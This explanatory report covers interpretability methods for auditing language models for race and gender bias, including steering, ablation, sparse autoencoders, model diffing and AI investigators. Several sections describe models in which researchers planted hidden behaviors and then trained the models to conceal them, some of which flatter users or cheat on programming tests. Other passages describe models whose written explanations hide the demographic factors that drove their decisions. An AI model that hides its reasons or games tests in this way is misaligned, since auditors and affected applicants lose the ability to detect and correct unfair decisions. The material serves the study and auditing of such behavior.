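6. The auditor calculates how steeply the output changes and compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance.

In step 4, Cyberey and colleagues refine the usual subtraction of averages. They measure activations relative to those for neutral texts and give more weight to texts for which the model's output probabilities lean strongly toward one end of the concept. The direction therefore depends on the model's associations as well as human labels.

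Step 5 uses this formula:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here h is the list of activations for a token, h₀ is the average for neutral texts, and v̂ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1. The projection ρ measures how much of the concept the token's activations already contain. Subtracting ρv̂ removes that amount, so every input starts from the same neutral point. The auditor then adds λv, where v is the same direction rescaled and λ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The rescaling is meant to keep the edits within the range of signals the model produces for texts about the concept.

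The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs as λ changes. A slope close to zero satisfies an invariance requirement.

### A worked case

Suppose the invented tenant-screening model had only two activations at the chosen layer instead of thousands. The activations average (1.5, 2.0) on texts associated with Black speakers, (−1.5, −2.0) on texts associated with White speakers, and (0, 0) on neutral texts. The difference between the first two averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the rescaled direction v is twice as long as v̂, or (1.2, 1.6).

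An application produces the activations (2.2, −0.4). Its projection is:

ρ = 2.2 × 0.6 + (−0.4) × 0.8 = 1.0

Removing it leaves (1.6, −1.2). For simplicity, suppose the remaining layers compute the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits as 0.34 times the first activation minus 0.38 times the second. The vendor's software converts the gap into a score as before.

| Setting | Activations | Logit gap | Score |
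|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2.2, −0.4) | 0.90 | 71 |
| λ = −1 (toward White) | (0.4, −2.8) | 1.20 | 77 |
| λ = 0 (neutral) | (1.6, −1.2) | 1.00 | 73 |
| λ = 1 (toward Black) | (2.8, 0.4) | 0.80 | 69 |

The score falls by about 4 points for each unit of λ, and at λ = 1 the application drops below the cutoff of 70 and gets a "high risk" label. The model fails the invariance requirement because its scoring weights (0.34, −0.38) point partly along the race direction. If the weight vector were at right angles to the race direction, steering would move the activations without changing the score.

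### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tried their audit on three general open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 8B) and three specialized ones for law, finance and medicine. They simulated four kinds of decision:

- **Judicial.** The model decided whether to convict a defendant, and whether to impose death or life in prison, when the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The statements came in 500 pairs, one in African American English and one in the English more common among White Americans.
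- **Credit.** The model rated 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks.
- **Admissions.** The model decided whether a university should admit an applicant, given a first name, grades, activities and recommendation letters.
- **Medical.** The model answered medical exam questions about patients of different sexes and ethnicities.

For comparison, they ran an ordinary black-box test that changed the stated gender or ethnicity, the name, or the dialect. The table shows the credit and conviction results where the two methods differed most. A positive figure means more "Bad" ratings for women or more convictions for Black speakers.

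| Decision and model | Black-box gap (percentage points) | Internal sensitivity (points per unit of λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 |
| Credit, Fin-Llama3 (finance) | 1.10 | −3.66 |
| Conviction, Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | 3.21 |
| Conviction, Ministral 8B | −0.29 | 6.61 |
| Conviction, Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | 19.66 |

Ministral 8B convicted speakers of the two dialects at nearly the same rate, but its conviction rate rose clearly when the researchers steered it toward the Black end of the race direction. Saul-7B, which was trained on legal documents, was the most sensitive model. On credit decisions, however, Qwen2.5-7B's internal score was slightly smaller than its black-box gap. Both methods found little bias in admissions and medical decisions, with differences below 1 percentage point for most models, which suggests that the internal test does not find bias everywhere.

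The two columns are in different units, so subtracting one from the other does not give the amount of bias that the black-box test missed. The black-box figure is a difference between two groups of inputs. The internal figure is a slope per unit of λ, which spans two units, so a slope of 19.66 means that Saul-7B's fitted conviction rate rises by about 39 points over the full range. The slope does not show whether real defendants differ by anything close to that range.

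### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether removing the direction for race or gender would close a gap that already appeared in the output. They asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

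Karvonen and Marks first tested four open-weight models on a simple version of the task and found racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models, including the closed models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaps reached 12 points. The gaps consistently favored Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

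The models' written explanations did not reveal these gaps. In one setting, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender changed the decision, and found no mention of race or gender. Asking three closed models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

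For the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find race and gender directions. During hiring decisions, they moved the activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This is nearly the same edit as Cyberey and colleagues' formula with λ set to 0, although Karvonen and Marks made it at every layer. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and were usually under 1 point.

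The edit also worked on résumés that gave no name and signaled race only through a college. Some candidates belonged to an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others to one at Georgetown or Emory. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference. College affiliation may also signal other things, such as prestige. But Karvonen and Marks found the race direction without using any college names, so the edit's success here suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

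The edit somewhat reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma 3 12B lost 3.71 percentage points and Gemma 3 27B lost 1.11, while Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B each lost less than half a point. The largest loss would matter to a vendor, but an auditor who uses the edit only as a test can accept it. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the gaps did not close merely because the models began to accept or reject everyone.

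Removing a signal that was already there is better evidence of bias in ordinary decisions than steering, which adds an artificial signal and shows only that a direction can change a decision. If an observed gap closes when the signal is removed, the direction probably helped cause the gap. Only the developers could repeat the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because it requires access to the activations.

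### Learned features in clinical models

An inspector can also start without choosing a concept, by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time, drawn from a set of thousands. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this method to two Gemma 2 models and the discharge notes of Black and White hospital patients. Only 4.3 percent of the notes stated the patient's race. In both models, the feature that best predicted race responded to terms such as "African American" and to mentions of cocaine. In the smaller model, it also responded to mentions of incarceration and gunshot wounds.

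They then increased this feature's activation while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. As in the hiring study, none of the models' explanations mentioned race.

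Switching off the feature helped with a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88 percent of the patients it invented were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64 percent, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46 percent.

More realistic tasks gave a different result. Ahsan and Wallace added a stated race to hospital summaries and asked models whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition. They also used cases about pain treatment. The patient's race shifted the models' logits in all five combinations of model and task, but switching off all the race-related features they could find changed the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by only 0.01 to 2.9 percent. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It significantly reduced the racial difference in four of the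 five combinations but overcorrected in the fifth.

Editing the model's internals therefore worked better than instructions in hiring but not in these clinical tasks, possibly because Karvonen and Marks edited whole directions at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a few features, mostly at one layer. But switching off features at five layers did not help. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes, so that no small set of features contains it.

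Feature labels can also mislead. One feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. An inspector who searched the public labels for medical or racial terms could miss relevant features, so Ahsan and Wallace recommend interpreting features again on text from the field being inspected.

### How far real applications move along the direction

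In the worked case, steering from one end of the race direction to the other changed the score by 8 points. Suppose that replacing a Black-associated name with a White-associated one moves the same application only from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.3. The score then rises from 71 to 72, and a paired test finds almost no gap. Both tests are correct, because the steering test measures how the score would respond to a much stronger racial signal than the name provides.

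Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, report an extreme example. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except for the applicant's name, to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between the two groups and added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applications with White-associated names. When they added 40 times the difference, the model denied nearly all of them.

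The average difference was about 1 percent of the size of the activations, so adding 40 times that difference is a large disturbance. But general damage to the model does not fully explain the changed decisions. Pushing approved applications with Black-associated names just as far in the opposite direction changed few decisions. Directions calculated from pairs of names associated with the same race also had much less effect, although these directions were shorter, so the same multiple gave a smaller push. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably changed decisions.

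Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the models suppress racial associations without eliminating them, and propose that regulators require internal tests as well as output tests. Their results support the concern that a later change to the model might release the suppressed association, but do not show that Gemma 3 treated any of the 3,000 applications in the original test unfairly.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives another reason for caution about steering in general. The study steered two models toward simple language tasks, such as changing verbs to the past tense. The pushes that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples of the task and one with scrambled examples. Pushes the size of that difference did little. A steered model may therefore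 reach the expected answer without passing through the state that normally produces it.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that passed a stricter test. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed its internal record of the current state. The model usually applied the next move to the altered state, 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, which is good evidence that it uses that record. An inspector cannot easily run an equivalent test on a screening score, because there is no comparable known rule for the next step.

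#### Checking against real names

Cyberey and colleagues have two replies to this concern. First, they scale λ to the range of signals the model produces, instead of using arbitrary multiples. This is an improvement, but they set the range with texts chosen to express gender or race. Loan profiles may contain much weaker signals, and the researchers acknowledge that the scaling may not represent the inputs in an actual audit.

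Their second reply is an experiment in which they inserted real first names from US birth records into the 1,000 credit profiles and left out any other mention of gender. The more often parents had given a name to girls, the further it lay toward the feminine end of the gender direction, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. In all four models they tested, more feminine names also led to fewer "Bad" ratings, as expected from the steering results.

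| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Gap or sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Stating the applicant's gender | −0.69 |
| Names at least 90 percent male or female | −1.26 |
| Only names at the male and female extremes | −4.26 |
| Steering | −5.11 |

The last two figures are close, so the internal test pointed to a bias that a better-designed black-box test could confirm. But the gap shrank to 1.26 points when the test included slightly less one-sided names. For most applicants, the effect may be closer to the ordinary test's result than to the steering result. Cyberey and colleagues ran this check only for gender and credit, so the much larger conviction results lack similar support.

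Inspectors can also check whether an edit produces activations unlike any that occur naturally. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the change caused by each edit with the ordinary variation in Gemma 3's activations over 3,000 trials. Edits at two neighboring tokens disturbed the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the answer, so general disruption is unlikely to explain those effects. An auditor could add the same comparison to a test for bias.

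### What else the direction may carry

A direction found from contrasting texts captures every consistent difference between them. Cyberey and colleagues found their race direction by comparing texts in two dialects, which may also differ in formality or in the social class they suggest. If so, a model that convicts more often when steered "toward Black" might be reacting partly to informal speech.

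*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found this kind of mixture in three open-weight models. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize patients' race from clues in clinical notes, such as the need for an interpreter, and looked at which words its directions matched. The direction for White patients matched words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", because Russian was the language mentioned most often for White patients in the data. Directions for Black patients matched words related to Haiti and the Caribbean. An inspector who used such a direction would test the effects of nationality and language along with race.

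When Cyberey and colleagues stated the speaker's race instead of using dialect, all four models convicted Black speakers less often than White speakers, by between 6 and 15 percentage points. Steering toward the Black end of the race direction had the opposite effect. Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associated a sentence with a group other than the one in its label, which could explain why the two black-box tests, one using dialect and one explicit, disagreed. The steering result might reflect how the models react to a way of speaking, while the explicit test reflects how they react to a stated race. A court that gave transcripts to such a model would need to know about both reactions.

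Cyberey and colleagues offer two checks on whether their directions isolate the right concept. One is to find the direction again from different texts, in which people wrote about their own racial identity or a different one. Most of the conviction results were similar. Ministral 8B scored 6.61 with the first direction and 6.39 with the second. But Saul-7B's score, the largest in the study, fell from 19.66 to 4.62. Cyberey and colleagues attribute this drop to the two directions coming from different layers and having different scales. That may be right, but it means the size of the study's most striking result depends heavily on a technical choice.

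The other check is whether steering disturbs how the model uses legitimate information. For each item in a credit profile, such as savings or credit history, they calculated a first-order Sobol' index:

S = variance of the average output for each value of the item / total variance of the output

An index of 0.33 for credit history means that this item alone accounts for about a third of the variation in the model's ratings. Steering along the gender direction left the model's use of the five most important items almost unchanged, shifting their indices by at most 0.01. Stating the applicant's gender changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07. The check cannot detect a concept that is missing from the profile, such as social class, and it did not cover the race direction in the conviction task.

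A direction can also play a different role than its name suggests. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, the candidates accepted by the Gemma models scored higher on the expertise direction, as expected, but in Llama 3 8B the rejected candidates often scored higher. The study also found that scores on this direction varied with candidates' race and gender in the hiring task, while hiring rates did not differ significantly. In Llama, it would be hard to say which group such a difference in scores helps.

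### From the base model to the product

Most of these experiments used general models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. When a vendor adapts a model, both its answers and the results of internal tests can change.

A developer's own training can greatly change how a model treats race and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared the hiring decisions of ten models, across 177 occupations, before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. The training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396 percent, the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. In the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, it also shifted each trait's internal contribution to the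 decision. By the final layer, the shift was in favor of female and Black candidates and slightly against disabled ones. An internal test of the models before this training would have given little warning of these effects.

The earlier version may not perform the task. Tripathy and Buckmann found that before its instruction training, Gemma 3 12B approved every mortgage application regardless of the applicant's credit score. Steering results from that version would show almost nothing about how the later one uses race.

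The vendor's instructions also affect bias, as Karvonen and Marks showed by adding company details. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a bias in the opposite direction to the one they found. In an audit of six models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, job advertisements that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates. The same base model might therefore favor a group in one vendor's product and penalize it in another's.

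An inspector who obtains the vendor's fine-tuned weights should find the direction again in that model, since fine-tuning can move it. The inspector should then run the test with the vendor's instructions and realistic applications. How far those applications naturally vary along the direction shows which values of λ are relevant. An inspector who has only the base model can use the internal test to design a better paired test of the product. For example, if steering the base model toward the feminine end changes its credit ratings, the inspector can test the product with strongly masculine and feminine names instead of relying on the "male" or "female" box on the form.

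## Comparing a fine-tuned model's internals with its base

A steering audit starts from a concept the inspector has already chosen, such as race or gender. An inspector who has the weights of both the base model and the vendor's fine-tuned model can instead look for what fine-tuning changed and use those changes to decide what to test. Researchers call this model diffing. It suits effects induced by fine-tuning, because a bias inherited unchanged from the base model is present in both models and doesn't show up as a difference.

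### Averaging the difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a simple method with four steps:

1. The inspector runs both models on the same 10,000 passages of web text, which need have nothing to do with the product.
2. For each of the first five tokens of a passage, the inspector records both models' activations at the middle layer and subtracts the base model's from the fine-tuned model's.
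3. The inspector averages the differences over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions. The effects of particular passages mostly average out, leaving any constant shift that fine-tuning added.
4. The inspector translates the average difference into words.

Suppose the invented tenant-screening model had only two activations at that layer. They average (0.50, 1.20) in the base model and (0.62, 1.11) in the fine-tuned one, a difference of (0.12, −0.09). A language model's final step computes a logit for each word by multiplying the activations by that word's weights and adding the products. The logit lens applies the same step to the difference. If the weights are (3, −1) for "rent", (1, 1) for "the" and (−1, 2) for "river", the scores are 0.45, 0.03 and −0.30. "Rent" scores highest even though none of the passages was about renting.

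Minder and colleagues got better translations from a tool called Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words and records the word the model produces next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answered ordinary requests, and its answers then resembled the fine-tuning data. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences, so nobody could have learned of the preference by reading the data. For this model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

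The researchers tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to play a guessing game with a secret word. An AI investigator that saw the translations and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An investigator with 50 prompts and no translations did so for 39 percent. Both had more trouble with the details. The first investigator scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30 percent of the models, and the second for 1 percent.

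The inspector already knows that the screening product's fine-tuning is broadly about renting. The inspector would use the method to learn details, such as whether the vendor's records taught the model to penalize dismissed eviction cases, so the 30 percent figure is the better guide to what the method could add.

### When the traces fade

Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns the same subject, a constant bias toward that subject can reduce the model's errors. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

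Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the subject. General chat training left few traces or none. So a vendor that trains only on 50,000 tenancy records would probably leave a clear trace, but it might not if it also mixed in a lot of general conversation.

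Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits instead of their activations. For each word v and text x, they calculate:

Δ_v(x) = fine-tuned model's logit for v − base model's logit for v

The method lists the 100 words whose logits rose the most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then counts how often each word appears in these lists. It worked better than the activation method at every data mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

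Kocher and colleagues also applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 odd biases and then trained to conceal them. The most frequent words included some related to at least a third of the biases. One was "chocolate", and the model had learned that recipes containing it earn higher ratings. However, Kocher and colleagues could match the words against a list of the biases. An inspector without that list would have to guess the bias from a word like "chocolate".

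The results also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, they included color words related to a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish. An inspector of the screening product should therefore use court records and rental applications as well as web pages.

### Learning one set of features for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once with a single set of features. On a given input, feature j has one strength, f_j, but it has a separate direction in each model:

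base activations ≈ Σ f_j d_j(base) + constant

fine-tuned activations ≈ Σ f_j d_j(fine-tuned) + constant

If a feature's direction has length 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature contributes almost nothing to the base model's activations and appears to be new. If the lengths are similar, the models share the feature.

Several of the same researchers showed that this reading can be wrong. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The usual way of training a crosscoder penalizes long directions, which can shrink a direction to zero in the base model even though that model uses the concept. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept in the base model with a combination of other features. Most of the apparently new features had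 one of these faults. A crosscoder that instead limited how many features could be active largely avoided both, and its new features responded to things like false information and requests the model should refuse.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that a standard crosscoder can miss a small change from narrow fine-tuning, even one that strongly affects behavior, because it uses its few active features to represent what the models have in common. Its method reserves some features for the differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained. An inspector who finds a feature that seems new should therefore run the texts that activate it through both models and check whether their answers differ.

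### Three planted clinical biases

Researchers test inspection tools on "model organisms", which are models they have planted a known behavior in. Most of these behaviors have little to do with discrimination. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One group of models chose a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another chose aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28, and the third chose low doses for Asian patients.

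For each bias, the researchers generated 1,500 exam-style cases in which the patient belonged to the target group and 500 in which the patient did not. They trained 603 versions with different methods and settings and kept the 163 that had learned the bias. For race, for example, the original model picked the low-dose answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers kept versions that picked it for at least 60 percent of Asian patients and at most 30 percent of others.

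An AI investigator, Gemma 4 31B, then examined each version. It knew only that this was a medical model that might be biased. It saw ten sample answers, three of them to cases with the target group, and had up to 15 turns to write cases of its own and read the replies. Another model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The investigator worked either with questioning alone or with one of three internal tools as well:

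- **Honesty steering** pushes the activations toward a direction associated with honest statements, and shows the reply with and without the push.
- **The Jacobian lens** translates activations into words, like the logit lens, but corrects for how later layers would transform them.
- **Sparse autoencoder features** came with automatically generated labels based on hospital notes.

| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers whose written reasoning used the bias | Average turns, questioning alone | Success, questioning alone |
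|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient, low dosage | 61 | 79% | 3.1 | Highest |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% | 3.3 | Middle |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% | 4.1 | Lowest |

Questioning worked better on models whose written reasoning mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). Part of that correlation probably comes from differences among the three biases rather than among models with the same bias.

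All three internal tools improved the scores for the race bias, which was already the easiest to find. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the scores by 0.21 points on average. An inspector would most need the tools for the age bias, because models almost never mentioned it, but the tools did not solve the problem of finding it.

Two cases show how a tool can help or mislead an investigator. A race-biased model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens returned "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the investigator correctly concluded that the model underdosed Asian patients. The investigator's average score for that model rose from 3.44 to 4.44. With an age-biased model, a steered reply mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the case. In one attempt the investigator used its whole budget on an imaginary link between bipolar disorder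 and lithium, and it did not test age in any attempt. Its average score for that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

When limited to questioning, the investigator used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent one might have found more.

Wang and colleagues also translated the average difference in activations between each model and its base into words, a technique with which Minder and colleagues had usually identified the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Whatever the training method, at most about 1 percent of the resulting words related to the planted bias, so the technique would have revealed almost nothing. The likely reason is that these biases operate only when a case mentions a certain kind of patient, and random web text rarely does. An inspector could compare the models on cases about Asian patients and then on cases about others, but would first have to suspect a racial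 bias.

### How crude training distorts the verdict

A planted bias tests a tool fairly only if the model otherwise resembles one that someone might deploy. Wang and colleagues compared two training methods for planting biases. Supervised fine-tuning makes a chosen answer more probable, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models with successfully planted biases kept 74 to 89 percent of the original model's medical accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and 88 to 99 percent after DPO, depending on the bias.

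Blending the new weights with the original ones preserved even more of the model's normal behavior. One age-biased model was just as biased after blending 80 percent new weights with 20 percent original ones. Adding general chat data did not help because it made the model's reasoning look different, for example with more bullet points.

Crude training can make a tool for inspecting models look worse than it is. Each model in an earlier set followed a hidden rule about which cars to buy. The models had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no", and some then gave no reasons when asked, which put questioning at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability, and changes in four measures of model quality explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement.

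Crude training can also make a tool look better than it is. When researchers taught a small model false facts about baking through invented documents, 23 to 25 percent of the words from the activation difference related to baking, but almost none did when they taught the same facts with DPO.

More realistic training does not always make a bias harder to find. Among the race-biased clinical models, those that kept more medical accuracy yielded more relevant words through the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.49). Among the gender-biased models, those that kept more conversational ability yielded fewer (correlation −0.40). Wang and colleagues do not claim that model quality causes these differences.

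For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion weights each to show one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. To hold the strength of the behavior constant, they matched how often models with the same habit showed it. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, led an investigator to the habit 41.1 percent of the time, but 16.3 percent when a fresh model had learned the habit by training on the first model's answers. Habits worked into a model's original preference training, the most realistic method, were often among the hardest to find. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found.

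The tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with its original version than when they examined it alone. This is good evidence that publishing base weights is valuable, although it comes from very small models.

A bias that a vendor creates by accident could be harder to find than one that researchers plant. It may be weak and spread across thousands of ordinary records, and nobody can confirm the investigator's answer. But it could be easier to find, because researchers sometimes train their models to hide the planted bias, which a vendor has little reason to do. A tool's success rate on planted biases is therefore not an estimate of its success rate on real products.

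### Internal tools against good questioning

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the broadest comparison. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favoring Russian interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

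| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering (internal) | 22.3% |

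Well-designed questioning worked at least as well as internal tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The advantage of the best questioning techniques largely disappeared on the hardest models.

Some internal tools surfaced the right evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Even when a tool helped, questioning could often work better. Sparse autoencoder features raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the helper-assisted techniques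 detected it in 15.

However, none of the internal tools in *AuditBench* compared a model with its base, and neither did the three that Wang and colleagues gave their investigator. Minder and colleagues' investigator could make this comparison and easily beat one that relied on questioning, but the questioning investigator had no helper to write varied prompts, and the models carried unusually clear traces of their fine-tuning. A fair test would give both approaches the same realistic models. Published scores cannot replace such a test because researchers have evaluated comparison methods on different kinds of models with different measures, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

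Questioning the model well also requires more access than most products allow. Someone with the fine-tuned weights can have it continue raw text or write a user's message, but an outsider cannot, because the screening product accepts only rental applications.

### What vendors and outsiders can do

A vendor has both sets of weights and can run these comparisons before releasing a product. It already knows what data it used, so the unexpected results are the useful ones. If names of neighborhoods or nationalities rose sharply after training on tenancy records, the vendor should run paired tests. It would still need those tests if nothing stood out, since the clinical biases barely showed up in the average difference. The vendor could also plant a known bias in a copy of its model and check that its tools find it.

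An outsider who has only the published base model has nothing to compare it with. If the vendor used low-rank adaptation, it could share its small file of additional weights, and the outsider could add these to the public ones. Sharing weights could expose private information, since steering a fine-tuned model can produce text that closely resembles its training data. A vendor unwilling to share them could run the fine-tuned model on an agreed set of texts and provide the logits, which are enough for Diff Mining.

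The simpler methods need little computing power:

| Method | Largest model in the study | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference (Minder and colleagues) | 32 billion weights | Running 10,000 passages through both models, five tokens each |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | 70 billion | Running 1,000 passages through both models, 30 tokens each |
| Crosscoder (Minder and colleagues) | 2 billion | Training a new network on both models' activations |
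| Investigator on clinical models (Wang and colleagues) | 8 billion | Three investigations per model and tool, about five minutes each in a trial |
| Investigator on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | 16 investigations per model and tool |

For the 9-billion-weight screening model, the first method processes 50,000 tokens. At about two operations per weight for each token, this takes roughly 10^15 operations per model, which a modern data-center chip can do in less than a minute. Crosscoders need far more computation, which Kocher and colleagues consider prohibitive. The screening model and the larger version of MedGemma 2, which has 25.2 billion weights, are within the range of sizes on which the first two methods have worked. Composer 2, with 1.04 trillion weights, is about 15 times as large as the largest model in these studies.

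## Training data, deployment records and closed models

An inspector who has the weights of both the base model and the vendor's model can run and compare the two. But the weights do not contain a readable copy of the documents that led a model to count an eviction case against an applicant. Those are in the training data, which few developers publish. The weights also do not record what the tenant-screening product did with a particular application, so the inspector needs whatever logs the vendor and the landlord kept. The developer of a closed model can share some of this without publishing its weights, on terms it sets.

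### Tracing an answer to the training data

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with their weights. For one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data amount to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all of this text for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. It works in five steps:

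1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data, so long stretches and rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
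4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the user's prompt and the answer together.

The search is fast because the researchers sorted the training text in advance, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

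In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a US mathematics competition. One line of its calculation worked out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that line word for word in the data from the last stage of training. The index covers every stage of training, so a match also indicates which part of the developer's work to examine.

#### A match is not a cause

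The model might have written the same line without that document, because its training data probably contained many similar calculations. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the answer. The documents are often only loosely related to the answer's topic. When GPT-4o rated the top-ranked documents for relevance on a scale of 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

The tool can also miss a document that influenced the answer if the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because every new name interrupted the match. A paraphrase would have a similar effect.

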